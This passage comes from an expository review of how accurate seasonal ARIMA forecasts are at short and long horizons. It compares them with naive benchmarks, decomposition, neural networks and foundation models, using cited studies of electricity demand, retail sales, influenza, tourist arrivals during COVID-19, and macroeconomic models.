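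In practice, weather-based forecasts might overtake forecasts from past demand sooner than the four hours found in this test. The data run from April to October, so they leave out the British winter, when heating demand is highest. The company's forecasters also chose the earlier day by judgement, whereas Taylor always used the same weekday of the previous week, which probably handicapped the weather-based method. This longer comparison did not include ARIMA, but ARIMA was the less accurate model of past demand up to 30 minutes ahead, so weather-based forecasts are more likely to overtake it before four hours than after.

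### Fourier terms and decomposition

Fourier terms replace the long seasonal lags with smooth waves. The forecaster adds pairs of sine and cosine curves to a regression and lets a non-seasonal ARIMA model handle what remains:

yₜ = a + Σ [αₖ sin(2πkt/m) + βₖ cos(2πkt/m)] + nₜ

Each seasonal period has its own sum over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a number the forecaster chooses. Three sine and cosine pairs can describe a smooth yearly cycle with six coefficients, instead of a state with 17,522 entries. Sharp morning and evening peaks need many more pairs. Every seventh wave of the weekly cycle is also a wave of the daily one, so the forecaster has to drop the duplicates. The method's main limitation is that it keeps the seasonal pattern the same throughout the data, while the seasonal terms of a SARIMA model let it change.

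Decomposition removes the seasonal patterns before the forecaster fits a model. One such method, MSTL, smooths the data repeatedly to separate a trend and several seasonal patterns. The software company Nixtla demonstrates it on hourly demand from the eastern United States. The forecaster predicts the remaining series with ARIMA or exponential smoothing, then adds back the latest daily and weekly patterns. In *Modeling and forecasting time-series data with multiple seasonal periods using periodograms*, Chudo and Terdik (2025) found that, on energy data, this type of decomposition followed by exponential smoothing was more accurate than TBATS, an exponential smoothing model with built-in Fourier terms.

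The choice between these repairs and a full seasonal ARIMA model depends on whether the seasonal pattern drifts. *Multiple Seasonal Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average Models* (Lisi and Grigoletto, 2025) extends SARIMA to any number of seasonal periods and adds a test for seasonal correlation left in the residuals. It compares the extended model, mSARIMA, with four alternatives, including TBATS and MSTL. mSARIMA forecast better when the seasonal pattern drifted at random, while decomposition was more suitable when the pattern was essentially fixed. The two applications are calls to a North American bank, recorded every five minutes, and traffic on a Los Angeles highway, recorded every ten, so applying the result to electricity is an inference.

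A fixed seasonal pattern favours averaging over many past seasons. Suppose demand is a fixed weekly pattern plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the last 20 weeks forecasts next week with a standard error of 1.02, while last week's value alone gives 1.41 because its noise carries into the forecast. A SARIMA model with one seasonal difference and a seasonal moving-average coefficient of 0.6, as in the airline model, gives 1.12. A regular season makes SARIMA accurate, but it also helps simpler methods, sometimes more.

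*Triple seasonal methods for short-term electricity demand forecasting* (Taylor, 2010) added a third seasonal component, for the yearly cycle, to double seasonal ARIMA and two exponential smoothing methods. With six years of British and French data, this improved forecasts even up to a day ahead.

### One step ahead and 96 steps ahead

One-step accuracy is especially misleading for high-frequency data. Suradhaniwar, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Time Series Forecasting of Univariate Agrometeorological Data*, forecast temperature and humidity at a weather station in central India, using 29 days of February data recorded every 15 minutes, or 96 steps a day. They point out that most work on such data tests one step ahead, which overstates how well the models forecast. SARIMA and support vector regression were more accurate than the neural networks both one step and many steps ahead.

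If a series' deviations from its daily pattern follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.98, the model explains 96% of their variance one step ahead. At 96 steps it explains only 2%, and the forecast is close to the daily pattern. A small error in φ also has a larger effect at longer horizons. If the analyst estimates 0.97 instead, the forecasts from the two values differ by 1% of the current deviation after one step and by 13% after 24, so a one-step test would hardly distinguish them.

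### What neural-network papers mean by a long horizon

In neural-network research, a long horizon usually means 96 to 720 steps, which is one to seven and a half days of 15-minute data or four days to a month of hourly data. Two 2021 papers, Zhou and colleagues' *Informer* and Wu and colleagues' *Autoformer*, did much to establish tests at these horizons. Both present versions of the transformer, a network that weighs all its past inputs against one another. The best-known datasets in these papers, called ETT, record load and oil temperature at Chinese electricity transformers, hourly and every 15 minutes.

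Both papers used ARIMA as a baseline in their single-series tests. On one of the hourly transformer series, ARIMA was almost as accurate as Informer 24 steps ahead, but at 720 steps its squared error was more than double Informer's. Readers could easily conclude that ARIMA fails at long horizons because it is a simple linear model.

Zeng and colleagues disputed this in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). The older baselines forecast one step at a time and used their own forecasts as input for later steps, while the transformers produced the whole horizon at once and were trained on the errors at every step. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the network with that of the forecasting strategy. When Zeng and colleagues trained a one-layer linear model to forecast every step directly, it beat the transformers on all nine datasets. On exchange rates, repeating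 the last value also beat the transformers, as the evidence on random walks would suggest.

An ARIMA baseline without a seasonal term is also weak in these tests because its forecast soon levels off and misses 30 daily cycles over 720 hours. A double seasonal model, or a non-seasonal one with Fourier terms, would be a much stronger baseline.

Newer models have not eliminated the growth in error at longer horizons. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) measures the squared error of a range of neural models, trained on 15-minute transformer data, at each step over the last four months. The error rose steadily with the horizon for all of them except xLSTM and Triformer. The result comes from a single dataset, and a model whose error grows more slowly may still have a larger error.

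Large benchmarks contain little evidence about seasonal ARIMA with long seasonal periods. GIFT-Eval apparently used the seasonal naive forecast in place of AutoARIMA on some high-frequency series, probably because their seasonal periods were long. Its averages for AutoARIMA therefore partly reflect the difficulty of fitting the model rather than its accuracy.

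## Weekly retail sales and influenza: peaks that change date or size

Electricity demand peaks at almost the same hour every weekday, but peaks in weekly data can fall in different weeks from one year to the next. A year is 52 weeks plus one or two days, so a seasonal period of 52 drifts against the calendar, and some years have 53 weeks under the international week-numbering standard. Shopping events also move. *Weekly sales forecasting using time series decomposition with irregular seasonality* (de Sousa, Ando and colleagues, 2026) places Amazon's Prime Day in week 29 of 2019, week 42 of 2020 and week 25 of 2021. For the 2021 event, a SARIMA model's 52-week lag falls in June 2020, in a week with no Prime Day.

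### One late peak, several errors

Suppose a shop sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 200 in the week of its annual sale. The sale was in week 47 last year and is in week 48 this year. The table compares three forecasts, each made one week ahead. The SARIMA model is (1,0,0)(0,1,0)52 with a coefficient of 0.5, so its forecast is the sales from the same week last year plus half of the previous week's change from a year earlier.

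| Week | Actual sales | Constant forecast | Seasonal naive | SARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 47 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 48 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 49 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Sum of absolute errors | | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The constant forecast is wrong in one week because it leaves out the sale. The seasonal naive forecast is wrong in two, the week where it puts the peak and the week where the peak occurs. SARIMA does worst because the shortfall in week 47 lowers its forecast for week 48, when the sale starts, and the surplus in week 48 then raises its forecast for week 49. Recent data help when a deviation reflects a lasting change in demand, but here only the date of the sale has changed. Ten weeks ahead, the SARIMA forecast would equal the seasonal naive forecast, with a total error of 200. A moved peak can therefore make SARIMA less accurate at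 short horizons than at long ones.

The mistake also affects the following year's forecast. A model with one seasonal difference and a seasonal moving-average coefficient of 0.6, as in the airline model, would forecast 160 for week 47 and 140 for week 48 the next year. Splitting the peak like this is a reasonable hedge. If the sale is equally likely to fall in either week, forecasting 150 for both gives a total squared error of 5,000, while forecasting the whole peak in one week gives 10,000 on average. Models that minimise squared error therefore tend to forecast peaks that are too low and too wide.

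A change in a peak's size causes less forecast error than a change in its date. If the sale stays in week 47 but brings in 250 units, the seasonal naive forecast misses by 50 units in that week only.

### Telling the model about the calendar

SARIMAX adds outside ("exogenous") inputs to SARIMA. It is the regression that electricity forecasters use for temperature, yₜ = βxₜ + nₜ, with a SARIMA model for nₜ. For the shop, xₜ can be a marker that equals 1 in the week of the sale and 0 otherwise. In the example, β is 100 and nₜ is 100 in every week of both years, so the forecast for week 48 is 200 and the errors disappear. The marker accounts for changes in the date of the peak but not in its size. Because β is a single average effect, the model would still miss by 50 if the shop sold 250 units that week. Estimating β also takes several past events, and an annual sale provides only one a year.

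As with temperature, the forecaster needs the value of x for the week being forecast. Public holidays are known years ahead, and a retailer knows the promotions it has already planned, but it has to forecast competitors' promotions, the weather and consumer confidence.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by using only old inputs. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* forecasts influenza 1 to 14 days ahead, partly from the rate of digital prescriptions. It lags every outside input by 14 days, so all of them are available on the day of the forecast, whatever the horizon. But even the forecast for tomorrow then ignores the latest two weeks of prescriptions.

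### Television sales up to half a year ahead

De Sousa and colleagues forecast total weekly sales of Sony televisions in the United States, using 574 weeks of data from 2014 to 2024. Black Friday week accounts for 5 to 10% of annual sales, against about 2% for an average week. Their method uses a set of analogous weeks in place of the same week last year. It groups each Black Friday week with other Black Friday weeks, and each ordinary week with the same-numbered week of other years. It then separates the logarithm of sales into a slow trend and a seasonal part, and forecasts the seasonal part as the average of the analogous weeks, with a small correction for recent deviations.

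De Sousa and colleagues compared this method with SARIMA, SARIMAX and Prophet, a Facebook program that combines a trend, smooth seasonal cycles and holiday effects. AutoARIMA software reselected the orders of the SARIMA and SARIMAX models at each forecast origin, with a seasonal period of 52. SARIMAX also included indicators for holidays and regular shopping events. The test covers 2021 to 2024 with a rolling origin and an expanding window. The table gives the MAPE, calculated in rolling 53-week windows and then averaged.

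| Method | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogous weeks | 9.1% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 13.7% |
| SARIMAX | 9.4% | 13.9% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| SARIMA | 10.9% | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Prophet, tuned | 11.7% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| Prophet, default settings | 15.3% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 29.5% |

One week ahead, SARIMAX was almost as accurate as the new method by MAPE, and its root mean squared error was 10% lower. Its accuracy declined faster at longer horizons, with an MAE 2% higher than the new method's at one week and 41% higher at 26 weeks. De Sousa and colleagues tested these differences with the Diebold-Mariano test, which estimates whether chance could explain a difference in average error between two forecasts. Chance could explain the differences at one and four weeks but not those at 13 and 26.

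Holiday markers should be as useful 26 weeks ahead as one week ahead, because the dates are known in advance. Yet SARIMAX's MAE was 14% below SARIMA's at one week and 2% above it at 26 weeks. Its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was still about 8% lower than SARIMA's at 26 weeks. The most likely explanation is that the markers kept putting the peaks in the right weeks while both models drifted away from the level of sales in ordinary weeks.

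De Sousa and colleagues were testing their own method, and the set-up favours it in some ways. They chose analogies by hand for one-off events, treating the US government's stimulus payments of March 2021, for example, like the Memorial Day weeks. A forecaster could not have known about those payments 26 weeks earlier. For SARIMA and SARIMAX, they treated the weeks with one-off events as missing data, so SARIMAX had no marker for the extra Amazon sale held every October since 2021. These events affect too few of the roughly 208 test weeks to account for the whole gap at 26 weeks.

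A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a simple benchmark at longer horizons. De Sousa and colleagues show that their method beats a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats sales from the last analogous week, but they make this comparison only one week ahead. SARIMAX's 20% error at 26 weeks could therefore be higher or lower than the error from copying last year's sales.

The new method's prediction intervals were unusually well calibrated: the nominal 95% intervals contained 95.2% of actual values one week ahead and 96.2% at 26 weeks. One week ahead, they were twice as wide in weeks with holidays or events as in ordinary weeks, partly because sales are higher then and partly because those weeks are harder to predict. A standard SARIMA model of log sales assumes constant variance, so its intervals can widen in those weeks only because sales are higher. However, the test included only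 four Black Fridays, and the method's forecasts were too high for some of them.

### A quiet spring and a volatile Christmas

Nascimento (2025), in the master's thesis *Comparative Analysis of Classical Models and Foundation Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, tests whether SARIMA fails when sales are volatile. Using weekly sales of camcorders, media tablets and toys in Portugal from 2022 to 2024, Nascimento forecast eight weeks of stable demand (March and April 2024) and eight weeks of volatile demand (November and December 2024). The thesis compares SARIMA with Holt-Winters smoothing, Prophet and two time-series foundation models, TimeGPT-1 and Moirai. The table gives the MAPE for spring, then for year-end.

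| Method | Camcorders | Media tablets | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 30%, 22% | 12%, 26% | 18%, 12% |
| SARIMA with holidays and promotions | 35%, 23% | 40%, 41% | 18%, 12% |
| Holt-Winters | 91%, 29% | 16%, 30% | 10%, 13% |
| Prophet, no outside inputs | 26%, 20% | 13%, 22% | 68%, 18% |
| TimeGPT-1 | 21%, 20% | 24%, 22% | 29%, 15% |
| Moirai | 25%, 21% | 7%, 21% | 7%, 34% |

SARIMA's percentage error fell at the year-end for camcorders and toys but more than doubled for tablets. Percentage errors make the Christmas forecasts look more accurate than they were, because sales are so much higher then. In units sold, SARIMA's root mean squared error roughly doubled for camcorders and toys and rose almost tenfold for tablets.

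At the year-end, SARIMA had the lowest MAPE of any method on toys, and its root mean squared error was within 2% of the best. This contradicts the thesis's conclusion that SARIMA underperformed for every product in both periods. Toys are the most variable of the three products, with a standard deviation equal to 73% of average sales, against 54% for tablets and 41% for camcorders. But most of that variation is a Christmas peak that returns every year, and the model the software chose for toys, (1,0,0)(0,1,0)52, starts from last year's sales. Moirai, the most accurate model for toys in spring, had nearly three times SARIMA's percentage error at Christmas.

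Adding holiday and promotion markers to SARIMA mostly made its forecasts worse or changed nothing. Nascimento's holiday marker covers only Christmas week and the week before, and the promotion marker covers only the weeks of Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Both were zero throughout March and April, yet adding them raised the spring error for tablets from 12% to 40%. They can only have done this by changing the rest of the model, which was fitted to data with just two Christmases. The markers also left out Easter, which fell on 9 April in 2023 and 31 March in 2024, so the "stable" window contained a moving holiday.

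For toys, the errors with and without the markers were almost identical, possibly because of seasonal differencing. A marker that falls in the same week every year becomes zero when the model subtracts the value from 52 weeks earlier, so it has no effect on the forecast.

The foundation models' lead over SARIMA is uncertain, partly because Nascimento used the test data to tune them but not SARIMA. For each product and window, Nascimento tried 60 combinations of settings for Moirai and kept the one with the lowest error on the test weeks. He also used test error to choose the amount of extra training for TimeGPT-1. Each window has one forecast origin and eight weeks per product. The thesis doesn't include a seasonal naive forecast, which might have done well on toys. It reports only the average error over the eight weeks, so we can't tell whether SARIMA was less accurate in the first week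 or the eighth.

### Influenza: a season without a fixed date

Influenza epidemics, unlike retailers' sales, are not announced in advance. In countries with a cold winter, influenza returns about every 12 months, but *SpecFlu-Net* estimates that the date of the national peak varies by up to six weeks either way. Health agencies need to order vaccines and antiviral drugs three to six months ahead, when past seasons are almost the only data available for a forecast.

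Hong Kong's influenza season is even less regular. Ali, Wu and colleagues note in *Forecasting influenza epidemics in Hong Kong using multiple streams* that epidemics there can occur at any time of year, and that two successive outbreaks of the same virus can differ greatly in impact. In *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong*, Yang, Cowling and colleagues (2015) counted 44 epidemics from 1998 to 2013.

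Recent seasons have been just as irregular. The 2025 summer season began in September and had caused about 1,220 outbreaks in schools, care homes and similar places by early January, against about 390 in the same period of 2023–24 (RTHK, *Summer flu season outbreaks 'mainly driven by schools'*, 2026). In 2026 the government declared a season on 2 July (*香港已踏入流感季節*, 2026). A model that relied on the value from 52 weeks earlier would have forecast a quiet July and a surge in September, two months late. On 4 December the respiratory specialist David Hui said that the summer and winter seasons would probably overlap because the population has little resistance to the H1N1 strain (陳, *許樹昌指夏季冬季流感季節重疊機會高*, 2026).

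*Modeling and Predicting Seasonal Influenza Transmission in Warm Regions Using Climatological Parameters* reports the same irregularity in an early attempt to fit ARIMA to Hong Kong's weekly influenza counts. The autocorrelations of the logged counts dropped to about zero beyond lag 2 after one ordinary difference, but faded very slowly after a seasonal difference, which suggests that subtracting last year's count removed little of the movement.

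ARIMA can then use only the momentum of the current epidemic. Suppose cases rose from 100 to 150 last week, and an ARIMA(1,1,0) model on logarithms has a coefficient of 0.7. It forecasts 199 cases next week and 243 the week after, and the forecast levels off at about 386. The one-week forecast may be quite accurate. But the forecast never turns down, and at ten weeks it is still near 386, when the epidemic may be over.

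Forecasts of hand, foot and mouth disease, another infection with irregular outbreaks, fit this pattern. *A comparative study of time series foundation models* covers weekly cases in Korea, Singapore and the Chinese city of Chongqing. One week ahead, ARIMA and the foundation model Moirai both did very well and were about equally accurate. Five weeks ahead, with 100 weeks of history, a version of another foundation model, TimesFM, was the most accurate in all three places. ARIMA's accuracy relative to the foundation models fell as the horizon grew, whereas SARIMA's accuracy relative to the LSTM rose in the cloud study, where the daily cycle was regular.

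SARIMA can forecast influenza less accurately than a constant. In *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, it was the least accurate of five models, and its R² was negative, which means its total squared error was larger than that of a constant forecast at the mean of the test data. No forecaster knows that mean in advance, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to SARIMA, but a model with a useful seasonal pattern would have beaten the constant comfortably.

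More elaborate systems also struggle with the peak. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes eight models that produced forecasts in real time. Most beat the simple benchmarks, but many of their curves were too flat and turned down too early. For example, some turned down in late January, although severe infections peaked in mid-February. As the split peak in the sales example suggests, a forecast is likely to be flat when the date of the peak is uncertain.

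Outside inputs can improve ARIMA forecasts of influenza, as holiday markers do for retail sales. In *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026) found that one ARIMA model with an outside input predicted US influenza hospitalisations better than combinations of autoregressive models.

Yang and colleagues forecast influenza without using the calendar. Their system estimates how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and corrects those estimates as new data arrive. New infections depend on contact between infected and susceptible people, so the simulated epidemic slows and then declines as the susceptible group shrinks, whatever the month. In tests on past data, the system could forecast both the timing and the size of Hong Kong's peaks.

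## Tourist arrivals: one or two years ahead, before and after 2020

Holiday travel follows the calendar far more closely than influenza does. South Africa's monthly tourist arrivals peaked every December in the decade before the pandemic, and many destinations have an equally regular season. Forecasters often have decades of data, and hotels, airlines and governments need forecasts one or two years ahead. Tourist arrivals are therefore a good test of SARIMA at long horizons.

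### Monthly, quarterly and yearly series

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared automatic time-series methods with models that use explanatory variables, such as incomes and prices. The data were 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier studies, with median lengths of 330 months, 110 quarters and 27 years. The methods forecast the last 24 months, 8 quarters or 4 years of each series from a single origin.

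Peter Ellis, who packaged the data for R, later reran the test with newer software, and his guide on the R Project site gives the MASE at each horizon. His percentage errors for the naive forecasts match the published ones exactly, but his MASE figures for them are slightly higher. The Theta method in the table combines a long-term slope with local variations around it. The naive column is the seasonal naive forecast for monthly and quarterly data and the no-change forecast for yearly data.

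| Horizon | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Theta | Naive | ARIMA ÷ naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.83 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.01 |
| 12 months | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 18 months | 2.09 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 24 months | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| 1 quarter | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
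| 2 quarters | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| 4 quarters | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 6 quarters | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| 8 quarters | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| 2 years | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 1.06 |
| 4 years | 4.57 | 4.35 | 3.87 | 4.40 | 1.04 |

The MASE can exceed 1 even for a forecast one month ahead, partly because of how it is scaled. For all three frequencies, the denominator is the average year-to-year change in the training data. Where arrivals have grown for decades, small changes in the early years lower that average and so raise the MASE. The last column avoids this problem by comparing ARIMA with the benchmark at the same horizon.

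ARIMA beat the seasonal naive forecast by about 15% one month or one quarter ahead. On monthly data the advantage was gone by the third month, and from one year ahead onwards ARIMA was 6 to 11% worse. Over all 24 months its average MASE was 1.60, against 1.63 for the seasonal naive forecast. The regular seasonal pattern makes distant forecasts possible, but the seasonal naive forecast captures most of that pattern by copying last year's figures.

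The seasonal naive forecast is especially strong exactly one or two cycles ahead, as Ellis notes in freerangestats.info's *Tourism competition data* (2016). At those horizons it repeats the latest observation, so ARIMA has no newer information to use. Six quarters ahead, the seasonal naive forecast doesn't use the last two observations, and ARIMA beat it by 11%. The same reasoning should favour ARIMA at 6 and 18 months, but ARIMA wasn't more accurate there, possibly because of a few wildly wrong trends. At 24 months ARIMA's MAPE was 35%, against 22% for the seasonal naive forecast, a much bigger gap than in MASE. Ellis also found that on quarterly data a simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

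Results for a single series can look very different. For one monthly series in Ellis's guide, ARIMA's MASE fell from 1.62 at six months to 0.44 at 12 and 0.08 at 24, so an analyst with only that series might conclude that ARIMA becomes more accurate at longer horizons.

Yearly data have no seasonal pattern to project, and ARIMA was less accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon. A typical series has about 23 yearly values for training, which gives the software little evidence for deciding whether a recent rise is a trend. The series did contain some trend, since the error of the no-change forecast grew 2.8-fold between one year ahead and four, whereas it would have doubled for a random walk. Theta, which projects a modest slope, was 12% more accurate than the no-change forecast at four years. In a follow-up contest on the yearly series, held on the data-science website Kaggle,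 21 teams beat the best method from the original article, according to KDnuggets' *Kaggle competitions update* (2010).

MASE is higher for yearly data than for monthly data at the same calendar horizon (2.67 at two years, against 1.68 at 24 months), but the three groups contain different series, so frequency may not be the cause of the difference.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues also found that, on seasonal data, two of their three automatic methods produced prediction intervals with coverage satisfactorily close to the nominal rate. Such intervals usually perform worse, and the long histories probably helped here.

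### Why steady growth matters

Steady growth of about 12% a year in the airline passenger data gave the airline model a large advantage over the seasonal naive forecast one year ahead. ARIMA had no such advantage on the tourism data, probably because tourism grew more slowly and less regularly.

Worldwide tourist arrivals grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1990 and 2019 (Kourentzes, Saayman and colleagues, 2021, *Visitor arrivals forecasts amid COVID-19*). Suppose a destination's arrivals grow by 4% a year on average, and growth in individual years typically differs from that by 10 percentage points. The seasonal naive forecast has a typical error of 10.8%. Knowing the true growth rate would reduce the error only to 10%, and using a growth rate estimated from the last five years would raise it to 11%.

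Kourentzes and colleagues, one of three teams in a competition to forecast quarterly arrivals in 20 countries, tested methods on this kind of data from just before the pandemic. They used 120 series, the shortest covering just over nine years, and moved the forecast origin forward through the period from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The table gives each method's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

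| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Theta | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| ARIMA with economic variables | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| No change | 2.35 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 1.00 |

ARIMA again lost its advantage within a year, this time in a test with a rolling origin, so the earlier result doesn't depend on one starting date. ARIMA's error was 67% smaller than the no-change forecast's one quarter ahead but 9% larger four quarters ahead, where the no-change and seasonal naive forecasts are identical.

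Adding economic variables raised ARIMA's error by 11 to 15%. Athanasopoulos and colleagues had also found that pure time-series methods were more accurate than models with explanatory variables. Kourentzes and colleagues point out that their data came from fairly stable years, when past arrivals were already a good guide. Their variables, such as GDP growth, were also yearly, so they couldn't explain changes within a year.

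Temporal hierarchies worked better. This method forecasts the same series as quarterly, half-yearly and yearly totals, then adjusts the forecasts so that they add up. The longer totals smooth out the seasonal pattern and make the trend easier to identify. ARIMA's average error relative to the benchmark fell slightly, from 0.951 to 0.937, and exponential smoothing with the same treatment did best overall.

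### The forecasts for 2020

Earlier epidemics, such as SARS in 2003, had mostly regional effects on tourism. In 2020, international arrivals worldwide fell 72%, from 1,464 million to 407 million. Chipumuro, Chikobvu and Makoni (2024), in *A Time Series Approach to Assess the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared a SARIMA forecast of arrivals in South Africa with the actual figures. They fitted a model with the airline model's orders, (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, to the square root of monthly arrivals from January 2009 to February 2019, and forecast 82 months ahead without updating it.

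The forecasts stayed close to actual arrivals for the first twelve months. In March 2020 South Africa restricted travel, and arrivals collapsed while the forecasts continued to rise from one December peak to the next. Monthly arrivals in the full record ranged from 29,341 to 1,103,940. Chipumuro and colleagues report a MAPE of 1.9% for the model, but this is most likely the error of its fit to the square roots of the training data. A 1.9% error in square roots is equivalent to an error of nearly 4% in arrivals.

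Adjusting the orders or coefficients would not have helped, because nothing in the data to February 2019 indicated that borders would close. The standard intervals were also too narrow to cover the drop in arrivals. For the airline passengers, the 95% interval a year ahead reached only 15% below the forecast.

*Forecasting tourism recovery amid COVID-19* reports that social unrest cut Hong Kong's tourist arrivals by 39.1% in the second half of 2019, and that arrivals in the first quarter of 2020 were 80.9% below the previous year's. A SARIMA model fitted to data through the end of 2019 would have carried much of the first slump into 2020. Its forecasts would have been less wrong than those of a model fitted to data through mid-2019, but only because the unrest happened to lower arrivals shortly before the pandemic did.

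### When last year's collapse enters this year's forecast

Once the data include the pandemic, the model's forecasts go wrong in a new way. Suppose a country has 100,000 visitors every month until its borders close in April 2020. Arrivals drop to 5,000 a month and stay there until April 2022, when they jump back to 100,000. The table gives one-month-ahead forecasts, in thousands, from the seasonal naive method and from the airline model applied to the logarithms of arrivals, with its usual coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6.

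| Month | Actual arrivals | Seasonal naive | Airline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| May 2020 | 5 | 100 | 17 |
| July 2020 | 5 | 100 | 6 |
| April 2021 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| April 2022 | 100 | 5 | 2.4 |
| May 2022 | 100 | 5 | 23 |
| April 2023 | 100 | 100 | 215 |

Neither method predicts the closure. The airline model then adapts within about three months, while the seasonal naive forecast repeats the old level for a year. In April 2021 the airline model becomes the less accurate of the two. Its seasonal difference brings back the fall from March to April 2020, and 40% of that fall (in logarithms) enters its seasonal pattern for April, so it forecasts a 70% fall in arrivals when nothing has changed. After the reopening it makes the opposite error and forecasts that arrivals will double in April 2023.

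These effects fade slowly because the seasonal coefficient removes only 40% of what remains each year. The 2020 closure alone would still lower the April 2025 forecast by 14%.

The error grows at longer horizons. From December 2020, the model would forecast 1,500 visitors a month from April 2021 and about 450 a month from April 2022, because it would repeat the drop from the border closure every spring. The seasonal naive forecast would stay at 5,000 a month and be correct until the borders reopened.

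The pandemic also inflates the model's estimate of ordinary uncertainty. In ten years of monthly data, the April 2020 innovation alone would raise the estimated standard error to at least 0.27 in logarithms, compared with 0.037 for the airline passenger data. A 95% interval for next month would run from about 40% below the forecast to 70% above it, even after travel had stabilized.

Forecasters usually treat the pandemic months as missing or give them their own indicator variables, as retail forecasters do with one-off events. This preserves the seasonal pattern from before 2020, but it can't predict how many visitors will return or whether they will come in the same months.

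### Forecasting the recovery

In the second stage of the competition that Kourentzes and colleagues entered, the three teams forecast arrivals through the pandemic. Each team took its best model from the first stage and used judgement to lower the forecasts under mild, medium and severe scenarios. *Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19* (Song, Li and Cai, 2022) reports the resulting MASE.

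| Team | 2019 | 2021, mild | 2021, medium | 2021, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 1.00 | 7.47 | 4.41 | 2.51 |
| Europe | 1.18 | 9.10 | 6.09 | 3.35 |
| Africa | 1.16 | 9.68 | 6.93 | 4.29 |

The Africa team's figure for 2019 comes from ARIMA with a temporal hierarchy. For 2021, each team's most pessimistic scenario was its most accurate, but the lowest error was still two and a half times the lowest error for 2019. The unadjusted forecasts, which assumed no pandemic, would presumably have been even less accurate.

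The largest errors were for Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Thailand, Malaysia and Mauritius. The Africa team's medium scenario had Japan recovering the most of all 20 countries, to 72% of its earlier level by the end of 2021, but Japan kept its borders closed to tourists all year. Arrivals depended on government decisions, which can hardly be predicted from past arrivals.

Forecasts for later years also varied widely. Visitor numbers in Asia Pacific fell to 17.3% of their 2019 level in 2020, and researchers including a team from Hong Kong Polytechnic University forecast that they would recover to 96%, 74% or 49% of the 2019 level by 2023, depending on the scenario. That range was too wide for a hotel to plan its capacity, but it described the uncertainty more realistically than a standard SARIMA interval.

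In 2023, a second competition asked 24 teams to forecast the recovery of Chinese outbound tourism from August 2023 to July 2024, using data only up to February 2023, just after China reopened its borders. According to *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (2026), combinations of methods generally beat single models, and explanatory variables improved accuracy. The 2011 competition had found the opposite about explanatory variables. The two results are compatible if these variables help most when a series' recent past no longer predicts its future.

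### Conditions for forecasting a year or two ahead

The tourism evidence supports trusting a SARIMA forecast one or two years ahead when the season keeps its dates and shape, the data cover several cycles, the trend changes slowly and no shock occurs. Forecasters can check the first three conditions in past data but have to assume that no shock will occur. In South Africa, that assumption held for the first twelve months of the forecast and failed in the thirteenth.

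The competitions provide less evidence on how many cycles are enough, because even the shortest monthly series in the 2011 data left more than five years for training. These conditions don't ensure that SARIMA will beat a forecast that repeats last year's figures. Growth also has to be large compared with its variation from year to year, as it was for the airlines of the 1950s.

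## Inflation and output: short-run accuracy and structural change

In the 2011 tourism competition, pure time-series methods beat models that also used incomes and prices. Economists had seen a similar result almost forty years earlier with the FRB-MIT-PENN model, a large system of equations for the whole American economy. The US Federal Reserve and economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania worked on it from 1964 to 1974 (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019, *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*). Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, found that the predictions of small ARIMA models rivalled or beat those of the large model.

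*On the Predictive Performance of the BEA Quarterly Econometric Model*, by Narasimham, Castellino and Singpurwalla, compares an ARIMA model of gross national product with a US government model. Cooper's *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (1972) compares the available quarterly models with one another. These tests helped make the Box-Jenkins method popular among academics in the 1970s.

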